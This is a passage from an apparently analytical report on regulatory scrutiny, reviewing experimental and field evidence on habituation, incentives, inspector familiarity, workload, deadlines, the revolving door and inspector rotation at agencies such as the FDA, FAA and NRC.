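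For people who actively search, a heavy workload may matter more than repetition. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study by Buser and colleagues (2023), in which airport screeners worked for up to an hour at a stretch instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their detection rate held steady at low and average workloads, but under a high workload they sped up and missed more as the session went on. This pattern fits a capacity gap better than habituation, although an hour is short compared with a career.

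### Inflation that grows slowly

Normalization of deviance, the process that Vaughan described at NASA, occurs only if reviewers compare each case with the last one they accepted. An experiment with jars of pennies once seemed to show people doing this. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, mostly students, to approve or reject estimates of how much money a pictured jar contained. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent.

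Participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups were judging the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group approved 24 per cent.

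Approvers earned 4 per cent of each estimate they accepted, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, an average gain of only 6 cents. Both groups faced the same incentives in those rounds, so money alone could not explain the gap. In a second study, 74 people reviewed 12 estimates and then made their own, with payment for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which suggests that the slow increase may have changed what people saw as well as what they were willing to approve.

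These results should now carry almost no weight. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the data behind their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Engber (2024) reported in The Atlantic that a Harvard inquiry had found that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies. The 2009 paper also gives 200 as the number of judgements behind one test in the second study, but 74 people judging two estimates each would have made 148.

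Vaughan's argument rests on NASA's records, so the failed replication doesn't refute it. But the failure does remove the main experiment that critics of regulators could cite as evidence that outside checkers miss slow change. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people's own cheating can grow through small steps, but sliding into cheating is different from checking another person's work.

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested whether professional auditors treat a small violation as a warning sign, not whether their standards slip over many rounds. The auditors read a scenario in which a financial executive either had or had not already broken a minor rule. The earlier violation did not change how they rated the risk of fraud, but they rated it higher when the finance chief was unkind and aggressive. They may have been right to ignore the violation,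 because in the companion experiment, with 65 corporate controllers and 69 executive MBA students, breaking a minor rule did not make people more willing to misreport earnings afterwards. Under an aggressive finance chief, it made them less willing.

### Near misses that look like successes

Regulators also learn from events in service, and some of the most informative are near misses, in which luck prevented a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

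Dillon and Tinsley then had people decide whether to take a risk themselves, in a game about driving a rover on Mars. The published introductory screens gave everyone the same data on failures and differed only in one additional paragraph for the near-miss group. People who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer at the same stated odds but did not necessarily think failure was less probable, so their choice is hard to describe as learning from a good record.

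How people describe a near miss seems to matter a great deal. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the abstract of a 2012 follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. In that study, people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A shuttle that comes home with a scorched O-ring fits both descriptions, so the wording of an inspection report could plausibly affect what the next reviewer does.

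Outside the laboratory the evidence is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research by Dow and Cutter on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after residents had been told to leave. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, Dow and Cutter found no sign that the false alarm had made residents less willing to evacuate. In a related laboratory finding, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that people judge a decision's ethics by how it happens to turn out, but the main preregistered test in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this. The finding concerns moral ratings, not choices about risk, so the failed replication weakens the near-miss research only indirectly.

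### Who pays the auditor

People can also fail to report defects because reporting them is bad for business. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the pollution readings to the state regulator. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

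At the treated plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. At the other plants, auditors worked as before, and the researchers used independent measurements to check how truthful they were.

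Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. They were therefore reporting at most about one violator in eight. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

Random assignment can also send a plant an auditor who has never been there before, but this probably explains very little of the improvement. Under the old system, false readings clustered just below the legal limit. A bored auditor would make errors in both directions, and only someone who knew the limit would keep reporting values just below it. Some auditors also worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that were not paying them.

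Incentives alone can therefore produce more leniency than any of the laboratory studies found, even without a long run of approvals. When a company pays its own checker, a clean record is weak evidence of either habituation or good work. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so their experiment doesn't show whether an agency should change how checkers are paid, repeat some of the measurements, or do both. They also studied firms that compete for customers. An FAA designee on a manufacturer's payroll has a similar conflict of interest, but doesn't have to win the next contract by being agreeable.

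### From the laboratory to an agency

A direct test of institutional habituation would give working inspectors years of submissions from one company while holding the share of defects constant. None of these experimenters did this. Most participants were volunteers who spent minutes on a task that did not affect anyone's safety. The radiologists and the Gujarat auditors were doing real work, but the researchers tested the effects of rarity on the radiologists and of incentives on the auditors.

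Several features of an agency should make lax review less likely than it is in the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that some laboratory misses happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon. An engineer who has weeks to examine a test report, and can reopen it the next morning, is unlikely to approve it by reflex. Aircraft rules also require a separate finding for each requirement, so a reviewer can't stop searching when the first few pages look fine. A certification engineer also sees much more variety than someone who looks at 1,000 similar suitcases, which should slow habituation.

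Several reviewers should help too, but only if they work independently. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of defects, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same defect 9 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and does not look, the pair will still miss 30 per cent. Real agencies will usually fall between these two figures, because colleagues share training, read the same company summary and may each assume that the other has checked the difficult part.

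Written records can help reviewers catch drift or give them grounds to continue it. Comparing a new design with the original requirement can reveal a drift that no single step would show. If reviewers compare it with the last approved version instead, they repeat the pattern Vaughan described, with an official document to show that somebody senior accepted each earlier concession.

Some other differences probably make an agency more vulnerable. Dangerous design flaws may be rarer than the targets in most search experiments, and the studies suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Reviewers and company engineers may work together for years and become friends, whereas most experimenters kept the checker and the person being checked apart. Volunteers lose only a few cents for rejecting a good estimate, but an official who delays approval of a safe airliner has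 to deal with an angry manufacturer.

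## Inspection records: what changes when the same inspector returns

Many agencies record who inspected which site, so researchers can compare how many faults newcomers and returning inspectors find. Habituation would lead returning inspectors to find fewer faults than newcomers, but newcomers' lack of knowledge would have the opposite effect. Unlike experimenters, these researchers don't know how many faults each site had, so a short list of violations may mean that the inspector was careless or that there was little to find.

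### Restaurants in Florida

The largest of these studies, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), covers Florida's unannounced restaurant inspections between 2003 and 2010. It found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. After allowing for inspectors' different standards, it estimated that a newcomer reports 13 to 18 per cent more than the previous inspector did on a second visit.

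Jin and Lee studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors, who marked violations on a printed list of 55 items. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, while returning inspectors reported 7.38. The gap was 37 per cent for critical violations and 22 per cent for non-critical ones, so new inspectors were not just reporting more minor violations.

When a new inspector returns to a restaurant, the number of violations reported drops almost immediately. Jin and Lee estimate that if the previous inspector had made four visits, the new one reports 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, or about 18 per cent of the average count. The drop between the second and third visits is only 0.013. The count then declines slightly until another new inspector arrives, when it jumps again.

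Jin and Lee found little sign that the state was sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants. A restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was very slightly less likely to get a new inspector, although one with more critical violations was more likely to get one. Inspectors mostly covered territories near their homes, and new ones often arrived because somebody in the area had left or joined the agency. Jin and Lee therefore reran the analysis using only the changes of inspector that local departures and hirings could explain, since no single restaurant can influence those, and found that new inspectors still reported more violations.

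They relied more on reasoning than on measurement to rule out capture. Only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. A separate branch of the agency set the amount, and the restaurant could appeal. An owner therefore had little to gain from bribing an inspector, and one who wanted to would have had good reason to do so on the first visit.

This is fairly convincing about bribery, but much less so about the cultural capture Kwak describes. An inspector who likes a cook may overlook a dirty shelf without a bribe, and that liking usually takes at least one visit to develop.

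### Attention or taste?

Restaurants also learn what their inspector cares about. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms but relaxed about food temperatures, the owner may scrub the bathroom and neglect the fridge. A new inspector who checks temperatures would then find violations there. Newcomers could report more for this reason even if every inspector paid the same attention on every visit.

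Jin and Lee separated the two effects by first estimating how strict each inspector was in general, using all the restaurants that person had inspected. In simplified form, their model for each category of violation is:

log(expected violations) = a × New + s + b × (s − s′) + other controls

New equals 1 if the inspector has never visited the restaurant and 0 otherwise, s is the current inspector's strictness, and s′ is the previous inspector's. If restaurants prepare for the inspector they expect, the result should depend on how far the newcomer's standards differ from the predecessor's, so b should be large. If inspectors pay more attention on a first visit, even a newcomer with the same standards as the predecessor would report more, so a should be large.

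The newcomer effect was large, at 17.5 per cent for critical violations and 12.7 per cent for non-critical ones. The difference in strictness between the newcomer and the predecessor had little additional effect. A newcomer who was 65 per cent stricter than the predecessor found only 1.9 per cent more critical violations than that strictness alone would predict. For non-critical violations, the additional effect was opposite to the expected direction.

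Restaurants could still be catering to an inspector's tastes within a category, since each category covers many items. Jin and Lee therefore tested four common items separately, and newcomers reported 3.8 to 16.7 per cent more violations, depending on the item. The smallest difference leaves little for attention to explain, but the evidence for attention as an explanation is good overall.

The inspection records don't show why attention falls, but the timing doesn't look much like habituation. On average, about six months passed between inspections of a restaurant, and an inspector would have visited roughly a hundred others in that time. If inspectors had become habituated, their attention should have partly recovered over such a gap. It should also have declined over several visits, but nearly all of the drop came at the second. Inspectors probably look everywhere on the first visit and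 then concentrate on the places where they found problems. That saves time, but it leaves faults elsewhere in the kitchen for the next new inspector to find.

Inspectors may also gradually report fewer violations as they keep returning to the same establishment. In the raw data, newcomers reported 32 per cent more critical violations where their predecessor had made one to three visits, and 49 per cent more after four to six. Inspectors with 30 or fewer inspections in total also reported 18 to 27 per cent more violations than others. They may have remembered their training better or not yet learned which violations their colleagues let pass.

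### Recalls of medical devices

Violation counts are a weak measure of inspectors' attention because the inspectors do the counting themselves. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, instead tracked later recalls of products from medical device plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The recall hazard, roughly the chance of a recall at any given moment, was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

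*A fresh set of eyes* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. When the investigator was new to the plant, a good rating predicted a 31 per cent lower risk of a recall than a poor rating did. When the investigator had been there before, the rating did not predict recall risk. About a third of the inspections (1,570) were repeat visits, so their ratings would be useless to an agency deciding which plants need watching.

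There is reason for some caution about the 57 per cent figure. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. Ball and colleagues also describe the rise in recalls as a post hoc finding, meaning it came from further analysis after their main test. The more researchers explore a dataset, the more likely they are to find a pattern that is partly due to chance.

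Repeat visits had no detectable effect on whether an inspection ended in the FDA's most serious rating. But if the plants were getting worse, as the recalls suggest, that rating should have become more common, so the investigators may have become more lenient. Siemsen suggested to Medical Xpress that managers get to know a returning investigator and let their standards slip. If so, both sides may have relaxed, and recalls alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

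The appendix also separates two kinds of repeat visit. In 1,147 cases, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and more recalls followed. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and each such visit was associated with a recall hazard about 40 per cent lower (coefficient −0.51; e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60).

The result for those 423 visits suggests that familiarity is not harmful in itself. Perhaps an investigator's knowledge of a plant is useful once something has interrupted the routine, which would fit the recovery of a habituated response after a break. The colleague's presence may equally explain the result, because the plant had to satisfy two people with different habits. Either way, this is the best sign in these records that site knowledge has value, though it rests on fewer than a tenth of the inspections.

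Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because a good inspection can also lead to one. An investigator who knows the plant might find a hidden fault and prompt a recall. But an investigator who returned after a colleague's visit would also know the plant, and fewer recalls followed those visits.

Selection is a more serious worry, because the FDA did not assign investigators at random. Plants whose devices needed premarket approval, which the FDA reserves for the riskiest products, got more repeat visits. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and found no sign that plants with more recent recalls got more repeat visits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for assigning an investigator.

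### Auditors in factories

Big clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. When an audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 per cent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

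Short and colleagues took care to separate this from real improvement. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first, whoever carried it out, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. Government inspections follow a similar pattern. Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, examined 549,398 workplace safety inspections in American manufacturing and found that citations fell by 28 to 48 per cent between a plant's first and second inspections. Many of those plants had presumably fixed what the first inspector found. Anyone who counts violations per visit without allowing for such improvement will greatly overestimate habituation.

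An effect of 4 per cent is small compared with the one in Florida, perhaps partly because a team counted as familiar if just one member had returned. Short and colleagues also counted auditors who returned after somebody else's audit, and in the FDA's records those were the repeat visits that turned out well. Who paid made a bigger difference, as teams reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, though this is tiny compared with the false readings in the Gujarat experiment.

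Inexperienced teams also reported fewer violations. The count rose with the longest-serving team member's years at the company, although each extra year added less. It also rose with training, by about one violation for every seven additional courses. This seems to conflict with the Florida study, in which beginners reported more violations.

The difference probably comes from how well the faults are hidden. Managers of auditors told Short and colleagues that experience teaches tricks such as how to detect child labour when no children are in the building. A dirty kitchen is easier to recognise. In this respect a certification engineer's work is much more like the factory auditor's, because the serious faults are hard to see unless you know where to look. The best inspector for such work may be someone with long experience of the job who is new to the site.

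### Offshore platforms

Oil and gas platforms are more like aircraft than restaurants or clothing factories are, because the equipment is complex and a failure can kill people. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) also uses something like a natural experiment. In October 2003 the regulator closed its Corpus Christi office in Texas and merged that area with the neighbouring Lake Jackson district. Inspectors who knew their platforms well now had to cover many they didn't know.

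Inspectors there can issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment, or shut down the entire platform. A full shutdown can cost the operator of a large platform more than $900,000 a day. Muehlenbachs and colleagues compared the merged area with the rest of the Gulf of Mexico, before and after the closure. The average number of earlier visits by the same inspector fell by about 0.9. Equipment shutdowns rose by 0.23 per inspection, a large change compared with the two areas' earlier average of 0.38. Warnings and full shutdowns barely changed.

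This avoids the problem that an agency may choose particular inspectors for particular sites. But the raw averages make the result look weaker. Equipment shutdowns rose from 0.38 to 0.46 per inspection in the merged area and fell from 0.42 to 0.29 elsewhere, so more than half of the estimated effect comes from the decline elsewhere. The timing is also a problem, because inspectors became less familiar with their platforms soon after the closure, but in the year-by-year estimates the rise in shutdowns was statistically clear only in 2009 and 2010. Merging two offices also changes more than which inspectors visit which platforms.

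The evidence on safety is muddled. The introduction and conclusion report no significant effect on incidents such as spills and injuries, but the results table shows a small fall in incidents over the following year, from an average of about 0.06 per platform, and no change in injuries and deaths. Operators report incidents themselves, and stricter inspectors may make them report more, so it is unclear whether the platforms became safer.

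Muehlenbachs and colleagues attribute the change in shutdowns to industry pressure rather than fading attention. They cite a government investigation that described platform workers pleading with inspectors, for instance by saying "there goes my bonus". They also read an earlier paper by Jin and Lee on Florida restaurants as evidence of collusion, an explanation Jin and Lee later rejected.

The offshore pattern fits reluctance better than inattention. An inspector who notices more faults should issue more warnings as well as more shutdowns. If only shutdowns increase, the likelier reason is that new inspectors are more willing to impose the costly penalty. This is not conclusive, because the regulator's guidelines tie each penalty to the severity of the fault, and new inspectors may have found worse faults.

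A returning inspector may notice fewer problems, or may notice them and let them pass. Either would reduce scrutiny, but better checklists could help with the first and would do little about the second.

### One inspector or a whole agency

All of these researchers compared inspectors with one another. If a whole agency becomes laxer, its newcomers do too, and the gap between new and returning inspectors can stay the same. Suppose newcomers find 10 faults and returning inspectors find 8, and ten years later laxer inspection has reduced those numbers to 5 and 4. Newcomers still find 25 per cent more faults than returning inspectors, although both groups find half as many as before.

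The adjustments in the Florida study would hide such a decline completely, because Jin and Lee removed all changes that affected the whole state in a given month. In their unadjusted figures, each inspector new to a restaurant tended to report more violations than the previous new inspector had, probably because reported violations were rising across the state. Individual inspectors were easing off at familiar restaurants while the agency as a whole was reporting more. Even if the individual inspectors were becoming habituated, this does not necessarily mean that the agency was too.

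These studies also don't show whether the absence of visible harm matters, because none compared inspectors whose sites had stayed free of accidents with those whose sites had not. They measured the effect of the same inspector returning, regardless of what had happened since the last visit.

Records of individual visits will also mostly fail to show any deference that has grown through rules and delegation agreements, because those are decided above the inspector. When the FAA lets a company's own unit make a finding, the change applies to every FAA engineer who works on that project, new or old, so assigning a different engineer would not return the finding to the agency.

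### What rotation might gain

Rotation, the planned reassignment of inspectors so that none stays with one company for long, is a natural response to these results. Jin and Lee simulated an extreme version in which Florida assigned inspectors at random within each district. More than 80 per cent of inspections would then have a new inspector, compared with 27 per cent in reality, and inspectors would report about 11 per cent more non-critical violations and 18 per cent more critical ones.

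They also simulated making every inspector as strict as the strictest one, which raised the count 12 to 17 times as much as random assignment did. This comparison overstates what training could achieve, because nobody knows how to make all 358 inspectors that strict. The strictest inspector may also have been citing things that didn't matter.

For medical devices, Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) puts the extra travel at $800,000 a year, or only about $8,000 per recall avoided.

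The estimate of 20 per cent looks high, however. Suppose every first visit carried the same recall risk, second and third visits carried 21 and 57 per cent more, and later visits carried twice the first-visit risk. Turning every visit into a first visit would then cut recalls by only about 9 per cent. The reduction could reach 20 per cent only if the plants with repeat visits had far more than their share of recalls to begin with. They may well have, since they tended to make riskier devices, but then the estimate depends heavily on how well the adjustments for risk worked.

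Ball and colleagues also tested a milder rule under which no investigator inspects a plant twice in a row. Ball told Medical Xpress that full rotation gives the most benefit and that the FDA seemed to have enough investigators for it. The milder rule still seems the better one to try first, given how well visits after a colleague's inspection turned out. Two or three people could take turns at a plant, and the agency would keep their knowledge of it.

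All these simulations assume that people would otherwise behave as before. Restaurant owners might clean more thoroughly if they expected an inspector they had never met each time. Inspectors might also put less effort into following up on a problem if they knew that somebody else would do the next visit.

### What rotation costs, and the rules in use

In Florida the main drawback would be travel, because inspectors who drive further do fewer inspections. At a nuclear plant, the greater drawback is lost knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at each operating plant, where they do much of the agency's inspection work. It sent out the first twenty in 1978 and, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, had covered every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

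A resident inspector can become too comfortable at a plant, so the NRC limits how long one can stay. The limit was five years in the 1990s. In a 1997 staff paper, NRC officials wrote that this policy appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but they were preparing to try seven years as they looked for a balance between objectivity and experience. By 2013, the NRC's inspection manual set the maximum at seven years. Inspectors could still serve at any number of sites during a career, so when they moved, the agency lost their knowledge of a particular plant but kept their general experience.

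The NRC also tries to pass that knowledge on. Its *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how an outgoing inspector hands over duties, so that the successor knows the site well enough to do the job. At plants that process nuclear fuel, new residents typically overlap with their predecessors for about three months, under the NRC's 2026 manual for those sites. Three months is less than 4 per cent of a seven-year posting but 12.5 per cent of a two-year one, so frequent rotation means spending a larger share of each posting on handover. A long handover may also pass on the kind of drifting standard Vaughan described.

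Bank regulators rotate their examiners mainly to prevent capture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years, according to *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A 2024 GAO review found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotated the examiners in charge at large banks but not the case managers who oversaw those banks, so a case manager could stay with one bank for many years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO argued that rotation would limit close relationships with bank managers and reduce the influence of any one employee.

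The Florida result probably doesn't carry over directly to banks and nuclear plants. A resident inspector stays at a nuclear plant for years instead of making separate visits six months apart, and may need much of the first year just to learn how the plant works. If the result did carry over, limits of five or seven years would come much too late, because most of the drop in Florida happened by the second visit. Long limits make sense if the concern is friendships that grow slowly, as it was for the bank regulators, but they do little about an inspector who stops looking in certain places after the first thorough check.

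Some existing rules address that problem at less cost. The FDIC lets no one lead more than two consecutive examinations of a small bank, which is close to the milder rule that Ball and colleagues tested. The NRC requires resident inspectors at fuel plants to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, to make them more objective. At the Comptroller's office, other staff review an examiner's findings before the bank receives the final conclusions. These reviewers can catch an examiner who played down a problem, but they are less likely to catch one who never looked for problems unless they check the bank's own records.

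## Agency records: workload, deadlines, staff turnover and jobs in industry

Reviewers can also become more lenient because they have less time for each file, face a deadline, or hope for a job at one of the companies they oversee. Any of these could lower an agency's scrutiny for years without anybody becoming habituated. Some agencies have records detailed enough to estimate the size of these effects, but the best records come from patent and drug reviews, not aviation.

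### Less time for each file

A patent examiner's work resembles a certification engineer's, though its purpose isn't safety. Examiners read a company's application, look for reasons to refuse it, and decide whether to approve it. The US Patent and Trademark Office allots them a number of hours for each application. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 per cent, so examiners on the top grade have about half as long as those on the bottom one.

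Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them as they were given less time for each. Examiners on pay grade 14 had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those on grade 7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

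A patent examiner who becomes more lenient right after a promotion is probably reacting to having less time for each application, since the allotted hours drop on that date while experience grows gradually. Years of service alone could easily have suggested habituation, because more experienced examiners do grant more patents. Lemley and Sampat showed this in earlier work described by the law blog Written Description (2014), and the pattern is apparently not just a result of stricter examiners leaving.

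Promotion can remove a second check as well as some hours, because the most senior examiners no longer need a supervisor's signature. That may also explain some of the additional grants. The grant rate measures scrutiny only if the additional grants were mistakes, and Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average.

A lack of time is especially harmful in patent review because the office presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse it in the time available is expected to grant it. In aircraft certification, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets the rules. An overworked FAA engineer can in principle withhold a finding, so a heavy workload should cause delays before it causes bad approvals, although this protection weakens if managers won't tolerate the delay.

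Restaurant inspectors' daily schedules have a smaller effect. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.2 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. By the fifth inspection, they cited about 12 per cent fewer than at the first (0.968^4 ≈ 0.88). They cited 5.1 per cent fewer when a visit was likely to run past the end of the shift.

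Tiredness and the wish to go home can explain both results. Neither is habituation, and an inspector who has slept should be strict again the next morning. But if an agency gradually added visits to everyone's day, its annual figures would show a slow decline much like habituation.

In the same data, inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place whose compliance was poor or getting worse, which is harder to explain by tiredness. A dirty kitchen is weak evidence about the next restaurant, so this somewhat resembles dishabituation, the recovery of a weakened response after an unrelated disturbance. Expectations could explain it equally well. An inspector who has just seen many faults may think faults are common and need less evidence to report the next one, as people did in the search experiments when targets were frequent.

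### Deadlines

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency committed to review deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept the deadline for priority drugs at 6 months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

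Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the law's effect on safety in the New England Journal of Medicine. They examined new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and found that approvals were more concentrated in the weeks before a deadline after the law than before it. According to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, the FDA had approved 97 drugs since 1993 in the last two months before their deadlines, and 14 per cent of these later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the 216 other drugs approved in the same period.

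The FDA disputed the finding from the start. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff then challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter's team replied that the association held after corrections to the data.

The dispute over data matters because the numbers are small. Fourteen per cent of 97 is about 14 drugs, and 3 per cent of 216 is 6 or 7. If five of the 14 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 10 and 5 per cent. The first group's rate would still be higher, but the evidence would be much weaker.

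The difficulty of judging some drugs might also explain part of the difference. Reviewers who disagree about a drug tend to use all the time they have, and those drugs may be riskier. However, the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too. If difficulty explained the whole difference, these late approvals should have raised the comparison group's rate. The study is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that a deadline can turn a doubtful case into an approval.

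Laxity caused by time pressure depends on how much time reviewers have for each file, rather than on how many of the company's drugs they have already approved. A familiar company's hundredth drug should get a proper review if it arrives in a quiet month, and even an unknown company's first drug may get a poor one if time runs out.

### Jobs in industry

Many regulators later work for the companies they regulated, a pattern known as the revolving door. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents also claimed more and were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

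This result alone is ambiguous. An examiner may move to a firm because its inventions are good, or because years of reading its applications have made its work familiar. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at other firms near the one that hired the examiner, since someone who wants to live in a particular city has a reason to please several employers there. Examiners were lenient towards these firms too. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring examiners, and less so in recessions. An examiner's familiarity with a firm doesn't disappear in a recession, so the hope of a job is the more convincing explanation.

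These examiners may have acted without prompting from the firms. Carpenter and Moss would probably not call that capture, since their standard requires deliberate action by the industry. The distinction matters little to an agency trying to protect its scrutiny. A rule that only punishes firms for making improper offers would miss most of the problem. A waiting period before an examiner can join a firm would reduce the incentive even if no firm did anything wrong.

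The revolving door doesn't always indicate leniency. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appointed between 10.3 and 28.9 per cent more former regulators after a large (one standard deviation) increase in regulation. The firms may have wanted people who understood the new rules. If firms hire for expertise, regulators who want industry jobs have a reason to become experts, which they can show while being strict. The patent results suggest that, at least in the patent office, examiners had a stronger incentive to please future employers than to develop expertise.

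Examiners may become more lenient as they start to think about leaving the agency, so someone who compared their first and last years there could mistake this for habituation. The restaurant inspectors Jin and Lee studied found fewer faults on their second visit to a restaurant, but they had no comparable career reason to be lenient.

### When somebody new takes over

Apart from any effect on attention, replacing officials can increase scrutiny because the person who approved something has a personal interest in its turning out well. For that person, admitting a problem means admitting a mistake. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this idea on banks, where a manager who has approved a loan may be slow to recognise that the borrower won't repay. They followed banks over several years and found that turnover among senior managers preceded the recognition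 and writing off of bad loans.

The old managers may have known which loans were bad. New managers have less to defend and a selfish reason to judge loans harshly, because losses they report in their first months count against their predecessors and make later results look better. Either motive would produce the pattern that Staw and colleagues found, even if the old managers had never stopped paying attention.

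A regulator who approves a series of amendments to the same design is in a similar position, because refusing the sixth amendment may cast doubt on the decision to approve the fifth. A newcomer could reopen the earlier decision more easily. If this explanation is right, the newcomer will be stricter only about matters that the predecessor decided. A predecessor who had become habituated would also have missed faults in entirely new work, so the newcomer would be stricter there too.

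Papoutsi (2018), in *Essays in Empirical Corporate Finance and Banking*, studied the loss of a personal relationship more directly. A Greek bank's reorganisation in the mid-2010s separated some firms from their loan officers but not others. Firms that lost their loan officer did worse when they had to renegotiate a loan. The old officers may have been too soft, in which case the bank would benefit from the change, or they may have known which struggling firms deserved another chance, in which case the bank would be worse off.

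That ambiguity is worse for a safety regulator, because a newcomer who finds no fault may not know where to look. A company's maintenance data may take years to understand.

### What the FAA could not check at United

In February 2026 the Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. Deputy Inspector General Behm told Congress that one-third of the responsible office's inspector positions were vacant (*Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, 2026). The office had to inspect 22 companies that do essential maintenance for United. It failed to complete 8 of those inspections in fiscal 2023 and 13 in fiscal 2024, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*.

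Missed visits can reduce an agency's scrutiny considerably even when its inspectors are as careful as before. Suppose an inspector who visits a site always has an 80 per cent chance of finding a given defect. The average chance across all 22 sites is about 51 per cent if 14 are inspected and about 33 per cent if 9 are, so scrutiny would have fallen by more than a third in a year.

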